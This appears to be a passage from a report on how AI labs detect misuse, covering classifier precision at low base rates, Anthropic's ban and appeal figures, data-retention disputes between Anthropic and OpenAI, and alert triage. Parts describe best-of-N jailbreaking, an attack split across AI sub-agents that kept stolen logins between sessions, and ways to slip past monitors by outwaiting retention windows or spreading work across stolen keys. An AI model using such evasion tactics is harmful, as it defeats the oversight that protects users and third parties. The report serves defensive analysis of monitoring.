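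The flag rate also limits precision. A system that flags 0.05% of conversations flags 50 in every 100,000. If only 1 in 100,000 is serious misuse, at most one of those 50 flags can be right, so precision can't exceed 2%. At the illustrative lab, the system would flag 50,000 conversations a day. That rate would be intolerable if every flag closed an account, but it is acceptable for a classifier used mainly to stop harmful answers rather than to select conversations for review. A false flag then means only that the user is refused one answer.

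In these systems, the first check flags far more than in the worked example. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip design that also surveys how labs screen traffic, describes a similar arrangement at Google, where a probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. For the illustrative lab, 8% would be eight million conversations a day. No lab could have people review that many, so the second check has to be another model, and human review can only come after it.

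Recall, the share of real misuse that gets caught, is harder to measure. *Exstill* cites an earlier Anthropic test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system, and none found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Both results are encouraging, but they only cover attacks that the testers thought of. Recall on real misuse could be higher than these tests suggest, since many people who misuse a model make no effort to hide it, or lower, since the most capable attackers don't take part in Anthropic's tests.

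According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, since there would be about as many true alerts among 52% as many flags (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). But we can't tell from these figures whether that likelihood would rise, for example, from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

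In tests by outside companies, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but some of the others may also have been real violations, since a company can confirm a violation and decide on something short of a ban. The 72% precision at fal depends on how common abuse is as well as on the classifier. If 1 in every 1,000 images were abuse material, a classifier that caught 95% of it would reach 72% precision by wrongly flagging about 1 in 2,700 harmless images. If only 1 in 100,000 were, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 270,000 to reach the same precision. Another company that installs the same tool may therefore get a much lower precision if abuse is rarer on its platform.

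OpenAI (2026) evaluates the classifier both offline and online in its model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, and devotes a separate section to understanding precision in the online evaluation. The distinction matters because in an offline test the developer chooses how many harmful images to include, and that choice largely determines the precision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* criticizes F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, for the same reason. Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a good F1 is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform once deployed.

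In the hijacked-agent study, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts fell to 0.4% with attacks in 0.1% of sessions. Another detector had a better AUROC of 0.936, and 23.8% of its alerts were correct at the 2% base rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks in the test, well short of the 80% target.

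An average can also hide which groups the missed cases come from. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's recall was about 61.3% for abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Precision would not have revealed this disparity, since missed images never become alerts. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing it, because other developers of such tools publish no model cards and nobody can tell whether their tools do better.

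The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. It gives no error rates, and the figures are in accompanying data templates.

Published rates are also hard to compare because developers count different things. Cunningham and colleagues report a share of traffic. Alfano and colleagues counted whole programming sessions, some as long as 1.02 million tokens, and their activation monitor wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless ones. A monitor that scores every token of such a session has many chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false alert, and a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges in a year has about a 39% chance. In practice the errors probably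 cluster on the same people, so most users would trigger no false alerts and a few, such as chemists, would trigger many.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives, and bans it overturns. These are among the few statistics about errors that any lab publishes regularly, but they do not give an error rate.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
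|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Appeals grew at about the same pace, but the number of overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded as often as in late 2025, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000.

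The totals aren't enough to tell what changed. A new automated detector may have made more mistakes, or one bad rule may have banned a large group of innocent users whose accounts Anthropic later restored. Appeal reviewers may also have become more lenient, which would raise the success rate even if the bans were as accurate as before.

A change in the stated grounds for bans is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic (2025) listed only breaches of its Usage Policy for late 2024, and Anthropic (2025) did the same for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. But the success rate in that period was still 3.3%, so the wider grounds could explain the later jump only if the mix of bans also shifted.

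The wider grounds for bans make the totals hard to use as a measure of misuse detection. Someone in an unsupported country who asks Claude for a soup recipe can lose their account without doing anything harmful, and someone whose VPN makes them appear to be in one might lose theirs by mistake and win it back on appeal. Neither case shows how well a classifier recognizes malware, and Anthropic does not break the 11.4 million down by reason.

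About 96.5% of the banned users did not appeal, which is the larger gap in the data. If Anthropic was right to ban all of these users and decided every appeal correctly, 0.4% of its bans were mistakes. If it was wrong about them as often as about those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The truth is probably between these figures, because a person who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal. But innocent people also give up or open a new account, and a spammer with a thousand accounts can appeal for all of them with little effort.

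The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert. Even with a perfect count of wrongful bans, it cannot be calculated from these statistics because they omit the number of harmless conversations or accounts. They also omit false alerts that reviewers dismiss without a ban, although reviewing them takes the lab's time.

Social media offers only a rough comparison. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal systems under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic's 10.6% is much lower. But many of the platforms' decisions concern a single post. In both cases, the company that made the decision also judges the appeal, so a low reversal rate may mean that the company makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them.

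### How far better classifiers can go

This problem may pass as classifiers improve, since a good enough classifier would raise hardly any false alarms. The formula shows how good it would have to be. The following table holds recall at 95%.

| Base rate | Precision if the false-alarm rate is 0.05% | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision | False-alarm rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
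| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 950,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 9.5 million |

Alerts about common kinds of misuse can be accurate enough for a lab to use. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attempt at spam, and a classifier catches nearly all of these attempts with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about two in three of its alerts are correct.

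If serious misuse occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold for even half the alerts to be correct. That is conceivable, since the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% was nearly eightfold and two more drops of that size would be enough. A lab could confirm that it had reached the required rate by running the classifier on live traffic and counting the flags. Outside researchers would find this much harder. The benchmark of single requests that Alfano and colleagues used contains only 750 harmless ones, and a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

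However, the next fiftyfold reduction in the false-alarm rate may be harder than the last eightfold one. A developer can usually lower the rate by raising the threshold, but recall falls too, and the table holds recall at 95%. With some monitors, raising the threshold stops helping at what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a "saturation floor," which arises when a monitor gives its highest possible score to some harmless activity. If a language model rates conversations from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless conversation in 500, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.2%. Finer scores would fix that, but they wouldn't distinguish a lawful penetration tester from a criminal whose conversation is identical. If such testers hold 1 in every 20,000 conversations and the classifier flags them all, the false-alarm rate can't go below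 1 in 20,000. With serious misuse at 1 in 100,000, at least five out of six alerts will be false.

The base rate can also change. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions, so intrusions would make up a smaller share of the total. Growth in ordinary use of AI models could have the same effect, and so could success against misuse. If safeguards led nine out of ten serious offenders to go elsewhere, the base rate would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. With the same classifier and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about 0.2% of alerts would then be correct instead of 1.9%, and reviewers would have almost as many to read as before.

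## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

A more accurate classifier is one way to get alerts worth reading. Another, long used in SOCs, is correlation, which means grouping alerts that share a user, machine, time period or attack method. Security staff put each group into a case, a file in which an analyst can judge related alerts and events together.

### Five weak alerts and one strong case

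Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer in Bilbao sets off five alerts in three days:

1. On Monday night, someone gets his password wrong four times and then logs in.
2. Twenty minutes later, his laptop runs an administrator's tool that he has never used.
3. On Tuesday, the laptop connects to a file server in another department.
4. Early on Wednesday, his account opens 900 design files in an hour.
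5. Before dawn, the laptop uploads two gigabytes to a file-sharing site.

People routinely mistype passwords, try new tools and send large files to suppliers, so an analyst who saw only one of these alerts would probably close it. Five analysts who saw one each might close all five. When the alerts are listed in order under one user's name, they look like a theft in which someone guessed a password, looked around, found the designs and took them.

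An invented example shows how much the grouping helps. The manufacturer has 5,000 employees, and an intruder controls one account. Each week, each of the five rules has an 80% chance of firing on the intruder's account and a 1% chance of firing on anyone else's. The rules then raise about 250 false alerts and four true ones a week, so 1.6% of alerts are correct. If the SOC instead opens a case only when at least three of the five rules fire for the same employee, it has a 94% chance each week of opening one on the intruder's account. Assuming the rules misfire independently, it opens a case on a harmless employee about once every 20 weeks.

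In practice, false alerts won't be independent of each other. Someone moving to a new laptop may mistype passwords, install tools and copy thousands of files in the same week. If one such person a week meets the test, about half the cases will be false, but analysts will still have only about two cases to read instead of 254 alerts.

This problem is worse at an AI lab, where false alarms cluster on people with unusual interests. If a toxicology student asks ten questions about poisons and each triggers an alert, the alerts may be one mistake repeated ten times, and counting them as ten pieces of evidence would make her look dangerous. Alerts strengthen a case when they concern different steps of one plan, as they did in Bilbao.

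Grouping requests incorrectly can also combine the activity of unrelated people. A misuse team can group requests by account, network address or API key, but a software company may send the requests of thousands of its own users through a single key. If one user asks about a flaw in a server program and another asks about remote access, grouping by key makes their requests look like the work of one intruder.

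### Misuse with no single harmful request

Correlation can also reveal misuse when no single request deserves an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. A student of network security might also ask both, so the link gives the lab a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misuse.

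Repetition can matter as much as content. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for analyzing requests together. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one answer. A lab that judges each request separately would see many successful refusals and might miss the request that got through.

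Agents make it easier to split up an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes an operation against roughly 50 organizations, drawn from Anthropic's September threat intelligence report. One AI agent assigned parts of the attack to others and kept the logins it had stolen for later sessions. An agent that receives only one task, such as testing a login, may have instructions much like those a system administrator would write. And if a session starts with a password stolen the day before, the theft isn't in that session's transcript. Someone has to compare the sessions to see the whole operation.

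Attackers also spread their work over several accounts or, like the hacktivist who used only stolen API keys, hide it in someone else's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. They stand out only when compared with the key owner's normal activity, which a lab can't know without some record of past use.

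### Other people's conversations

A SOC routinely keeps such records because they usually belong to its employer. A lab's records may contain a law firm's advice to clients, a hospital's patient notes or a bank's unpublished plans. This material belongs to other organizations and concerns people who may never have dealt with the lab.

Many business customers want zero data retention, a contract term under which the lab discards their prompts and responses after processing them. Even under this term, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report apparent cases, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic says that under its zero data retention agreements it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

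A lab that keeps classifier results but not the text can correlate activity only to a limited extent. It can see that an account set off forty alerts in a week, but it can't go back to a request that looked harmless at the time. The Illinois researchers did look back this way when they searched old connection logs for the intruder's address.

Another compromise is to keep only the text that a classifier has flagged. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does this for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full zero retention. Keeping flagged text would help against best-of-N jailbreaking, where many attempts are likely to raise flags. It would do little about Houze's two questions, since a classifier may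 find nothing to flag in either.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class. These include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, though Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. The change affected only organizations that had zero retention, because Anthropic already kept other users' conversations.

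Anthropic stores each prompt and output, and automated systems search them for patterns across requests. By default, no employee can read this text. If the systems flag something, an approved reviewer from a small group can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

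Anthropic's argument for storing data for some period is sound, because a system can't compare today's request with last week's if nothing remains of last week's. But as Help Net Security notes, the company has not argued that detection requires 30 days. The Illinois intruder scanned the network about a month before breaking in, so even a 30-day window might have missed the connection. An attacker can always wait longer than the window, though waiting slows the attack.

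Customers objected at once, especially sharply on Bedrock. Prompts to every earlier model there had stayed inside Amazon's systems, and the models' developers never saw them. Companies had put that guarantee through procurement and legal review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, customers now had to agree to let their data leave AWS and go to Anthropic, where it would be subject to human review.

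For a regulated company, this meant amending contracts and reconsidering the legal basis for each use. A commenter whose company handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that American law requires before a company can share patient records with a supplier. A German practitioner called the rule a deal breaker. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, worried that US authorities could demand European data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Another commenter replied that critics were confusing safety review with training. Anthropic says it does not train on business data without permission, but that doesn't solve the legal problem for companies that handle health data.

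Farris also criticized the rollout because the data-sharing setting went live at the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. The setting's activity also went to a different log from the rest of Bedrock's, so a customer's SOC that watched only the usual log would not have known when an employee switched the setting on. AWS later advised customers to put Fable 5 in a separate project and keep other work under zero retention.

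The arrangement on Bedrock seems to have changed since June. AWS now says it stores the retained text itself, does not share it with the models' developers, and uses its own staff for any human review. That answers the complaint about data leaving Amazon, but someone outside the customer's company may still read a flagged conversation.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had already said that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

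### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI said it would not follow Anthropic and would keep its most capable models available with zero data retention. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its existing safeguards for zero-retention customers judged one interaction at a time, so they could miss people who probed the safeguards repeatedly, coordinated several accounts or disguised an attack as routine research. The companies disagreed about whether a lab's staff needed access to the text of those interactions.

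In the main version of OpenAI's system, prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both versions, automated software examines related interactions together. When it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff still can't open the conversation, but the customer can choose to share material to appeal or help with an investigation.

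The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. It also relays The Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was courting Anthropic's unhappy customers. A commercial motive gives OpenAI a reason to announce a solution before it can show that it works, though it doesn't make the design worse.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement as one about evidence. In an interview reported in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. This was fair in August, but Anthropic soon moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

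### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers accepted the security reasons for keeping data, but many could not let Anthropic's staff see it. The customers' own employees already had the training and clearance to read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety.

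A public beta opened on November 23. With all the privacy options switched on, the system works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's responses go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, according to Pogorelec.
2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys and sets the rules for who can open it. With customer-managed keys, Anthropic's systems still use the key, but the customer's audit log records each use.
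3. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive hacking or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.
4. If the monitor flags a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. The case contains no prompts or responses, and the customer can collect it from storage or through an API.
5. The customer's security team opens the flagged transcripts in its own storage, judges them and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explained.

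Customers can feed Safety Cases into their SIEM, the system where a SOC collects its logs and alerts. A security analyst at a bank may then see an alert about suspicious use of Claude next to one about a failed login. The analyst now reviews misuse alerts too, and the bank takes on the extra work.

On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and reading the data.

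| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI in a planned version | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider by default | The customer | The customer |
| What the monitor reads | All prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
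| Who can review flagged text | Approved staff at Anthropic, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer | The customer |

Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system is ready for them. On Bedrock, this exception runs through December 31, 2026. For these customers, Anthropic has gone several months without monitoring that it had called essential. It may have judged that approved banks and insurers were unlikely to misuse the models. But thieves also steal keys from honest companies, and during the exception Anthropic has no stored text to search for signs of such theft.

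### A stolen key

Suppose a developer at an insurance company accidentally publishes the company's API key with some code. A thief finds the key and uses Claude at night to look for flaws in other companies' servers. The monitor compares this traffic with the insurer's earlier use, flags the difference and creates a Safety Case, which arrives in the insurer's SIEM.

The insurer's analysts can now phone the developer, ask whether anyone has ordered a penetration test, and check whether the requests came from the company's own network, none of which the lab's staff could do. If they find no innocent explanation, they cancel the key. The customer and the lab both want to stop the thief, and the customer has better evidence, so its staff are probably better reviewers of this alert than Anthropic's would be.

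Customers have to review a case in time to act on it. A large bank may have analysts on duty all night, while a smaller company may not open the case until Monday. An attacker who has broken into the customer's cloud account might delete the stored conversations before anyone looks. SOCs guard against this by keeping important logs where someone using a stolen employee account can't alter them, and customers would need to do the same with their Claude records.

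A more capable thief could divide the work among API keys stolen from several companies. Each company would then hold only part of the evidence, and an analyst at one has no right to see another's conversations. Only a monitor that compared conversations across all the companies could connect the evidence. A lab that held all the text itself could certainly do this, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's post explains whether the monitors can link activity between customers whose data is stored separately under different encryption keys.

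### A customer that is the wrongdoer

Suppose the directors of a registered investment firm are using Claude to write to pensioners about bonds that don't exist. The monitor flags the pattern and sends the case to the firm. The directors learn that something about their activity stood out, and they can change it. They can also claim that the messages were part of a fraud-awareness course.

An ordinary SOC has the same weakness when the chief executive is the thief, because it works for the chief executive, but most of its suspects are outsiders or junior employees. A dishonest employee at an honest insurer is a similar case, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should handle it well as long as the employee isn't on the security team. Misuse is harder to handle when the whole organization benefits from it.

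Anthropic's main protection is to choose who gets the system. Organizations must apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says completing the form does not guarantee access. This should keep out anonymous criminals and many shell companies. Neither company has extended its system to consumer accounts, where anyone can sign up and the labs don't offer zero data retention. Eligibility checks can establish that a firm exists and seems reputable, but a fraudulent firm may have worked hard to appear reputable.

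The labs also keep some power to act without reading the text. OpenAI can enforce its rules based on the category and severity it receives. AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious activity and may suspend one that doesn't respond. A customer that never answers its Safety Cases might also attract attention under the reporting step in Anthropic's beta.

A dishonest customer will probably answer, however, and the lab must then decide whether to believe it. Suppose OpenAI receives a "hacking, severe" signal from a company that sells security tests. If the company says its staff were carrying out a lawful test, the lab can accept the explanation, ask for the transcripts or close the account. Closing accounts on the signal alone would be unfair if most signals about rare misuse are false. Careful vetting makes this more likely, because a smaller share of approved customers will be misusing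 the model. If the lab asks for transcripts, honest and dishonest law firms alike may refuse because they have promised to keep their clients' affairs confidential.

Companies that resell access fall somewhere between the honest insurer and the fraudulent firm. Suppose a coding service built on Claude has thousands of users. It doesn't want to help criminals, but it loses revenue each time it closes a paying account. Much like the lab, it also has to investigate people it knows only from their use of the product. Having the service review its own users keeps their code from Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't give the reviewer much better evidence.

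The June rule let Anthropic's staff read a suspicious conversation without asking the customer, which helps when the customer is the one misusing the model. The newer system gives up that ability but handles stolen keys better in most respects. Which advantage matters more depends on how much serious misuse comes from approved businesses and how much from people who have stolen their credentials. Neither lab has published that comparison.

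### The problem of verification

Customers who accept either system have to trust claims about software they can't inspect. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that "Our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it." The monitor has to decrypt the text to read it, whoever owns the storage. When the article appeared in August, neither company had explained how this worked, disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit. Anthropic has since named the broad categories its monitor looks for, but a category such as offensive hacking doesn't specify where lawful testing ends.

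Gogia considered the design entirely feasible, since security products have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thought verification was the hard part. A system can't detect behavior over time without storing something, so customers need to know what the monitor stores, where, and for how long. He also warned that OpenAI's system was not a forensic record, and that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer.

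Customer-held keys partly address this, because the audit log shows the customer when the monitor used the key to open the data. The log can't show what the software did with the text afterwards, or whether the signal it sent to the lab contained more than a category and a severity. To check that, an independent auditor would have to examine the code and confirm that the same code was running on the customer's data.

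Legal access to stored conversations is also uncertain. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. But if those customers now store months of conversations in their own cloud accounts for monitoring, there are records to seek. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a lawsuit against the lab could reach them.

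OpenAI promised to answer the technical questions in a white paper in September. The Next Web observed that, until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the central claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had published the paper.

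## Triage of flagged activity by people and models

Flagged cases first go through triage, whether they are sent to the lab or to a customer's security team. A reviewer quickly decides whether to close, investigate or escalate each case. A reviewer at a lab might escalate a case to a biologist if the user asked about growing a pathogen.

Triage comes after detection, which only selects the activity that enters the queue, and before investigation, which can take weeks because the investigator tries to reconstruct everything an attacker did. *HESP* (2026), a paper on triage by language models, describes triage as ending in a single verdict that gives the cause of the alert and the evidence for it. First-tier analysts often have to act before they have established that much. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts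 the usual limit at one to five minutes per alert.

### What a first-tier analyst checks

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe this work from the inside. Two doctoral students on their team joined the SOC of a large university as first-tier analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork. When an alert reported contact with a suspicious outside address, an analyst there would:

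1. look up the outside address in threat-intelligence services to see whether anyone had reported it as malicious;
2. search the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it;
3. use the university's records of address assignments to find the device;
4. look up the device's registered owner.

Each system had its own login and search language, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging whether alerts were real.

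The order of the checks matters too. *HESP* gives the example of a web server that suddenly records many failed logins and errors. Someone may be trying stolen passwords, but the cause could also be an authorized scan, or an administrator's page exposed to the internet by mistake. A threat-intelligence lookup on the busiest address is slow and gives the same result for three of the possible causes. One quick query of the administrator's page settings can confirm or rule out the exposed page, but an analyst will run it only if they have thought of that explanation.

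At a lab, the easy things to check are probably the account's earlier alerts, its age, and whether it belongs to an approved security firm. These checks could clear many penetration testers, though they can't prove that a target has agreed to a test.

### In what order to open the alerts

*SAIBERSOC* (2020), which presents a method for testing SOCs with simulated attacks, points out that no SOC can investigate everything. When a team can't clear its queue, the order of the alerts determines which ones people read in time and which they never reach. Suppose three alerts are waiting at a lab at 9:15. The numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

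| Alert | Arrived | Classifier score | Chance that it is real | Harm if real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank scam emails | 9:00 | 0.80 | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Fake restaurant reviews | 9:05 | 0.97 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Growing a pathogen | 9:10 | 0.60 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

A reviewer who takes alerts as they arrive opens the scam alert first, then the reviews, then the pathogen question. Sorting by score puts the reviews first, then the scam, then the pathogen question. Sorting by expected harm, which is the chance that an alert is real multiplied by the harm if it is, puts the pathogen question first, then the scam, then the reviews.

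The score and the chance that an alert is real differ so much because real pathogen cases are very rare. This rarity also makes the 2% hard to estimate. If only 1 in 10,000 such alerts were real, the expected harm would be 1 and the pathogen question would drop to last place. A lab that has never confirmed a case can hardly tell whether 2% or 1 in 10,000 is closer to the truth.

Sorting alerts by expected harm also leaves scam alerts unopened for as long as pathogen alerts keep arriving. A team can avoid this by reserving some reviewers' time for each kind of misuse. It should also count only the harm that a quick review can still prevent. If a classifier has already blocked the pathogen answer, waiting until the afternoon to review it may do little harm, while a scammer sends more emails every hour.

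*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests ways of ranking people and machines by the warning signals about them. It uses a simulation of a large company's computer systems, modeled on what Google has published about its own. If analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day, adding up the signals about each person or machine would let them find 2% of the attacks. Treating the signals as separate probabilities and combining those would raise the share to 10%, and also discounting each signal by how often its rule fired would raise it to 49%.

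In the version that reached 49%, a signal with score s from a rule that fires f times a day gets this weight:

weight = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

A signal of 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.008 if the rule fires 990 times a day. A misuse team could use this discount for frequent rules to keep thousands of alerts about toxicology students from filling the top of the queue. But it would also lower the rank of a real poisoner's alert from the same rule, and rarity doesn't measure harm, so the team would need an estimate of harm too.

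Ranking gets harder as an organization grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, one of his better systems found only 32% of attacks within the same limit, down from 62%. The computation per event barely changed. A lab with a growing number of users should expect its reviewers to face the same problem.

### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) examines whether analysts can both make and justify triage decisions. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region worked through six cases that their own systems had raised some weeks earlier.

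The cases covered 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. Four cases were false alarms, including one set off by a scheduled scan for weaknesses. Two were real, and in one of these a computer had tried to contact an attacker's control server. The analysts had 30 minutes for all the cases and could use their normal tools, but no AI. For each case, they had to call the alarm true or false and write down why. An explanation counted if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would help a colleague, so "This is suspicious" did not count.

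The analysts made 60 of the 72 decisions correctly, or 83%. Only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation, which is 37%, or 39% excluding the three that had no explanation. The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds, because an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

All 12 analysts recognized the scheduled scan, and eight explained it, helped by an internal database that listed the scanning server. In another case, 11 recognized that traffic from the company's developers was harmless, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal.

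Neither experience nor confidence was a good guide to performance. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest sets of explanations. A very confident participant finished in 18 minutes without looking at details such as addresses and domains. Many analysts complained of missing information, though nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Three of the best performers compared the logs with the database and looked for related events.

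The study covered one SOC and a small group of analysts. Five minutes per case leaves little time for writing, so some analysts may have known more than they wrote. Moosmann and colleagues suspect that intuition drove many of the correct decisions, but allow that the analysts may have had reasons they couldn't express. Either way, a colleague reading the file later would not have found the reasons there.

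### Reasons when a customer can appeal

A SOC that correctly disconnects a server can often get by with a poor explanation, but a banned user can ask for a better one. Users who believe Anthropic banned them wrongly can submit an appeal form, and its Safeguards team can then look into why the account was disabled. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would fill 23 eight-hour shifts every day.

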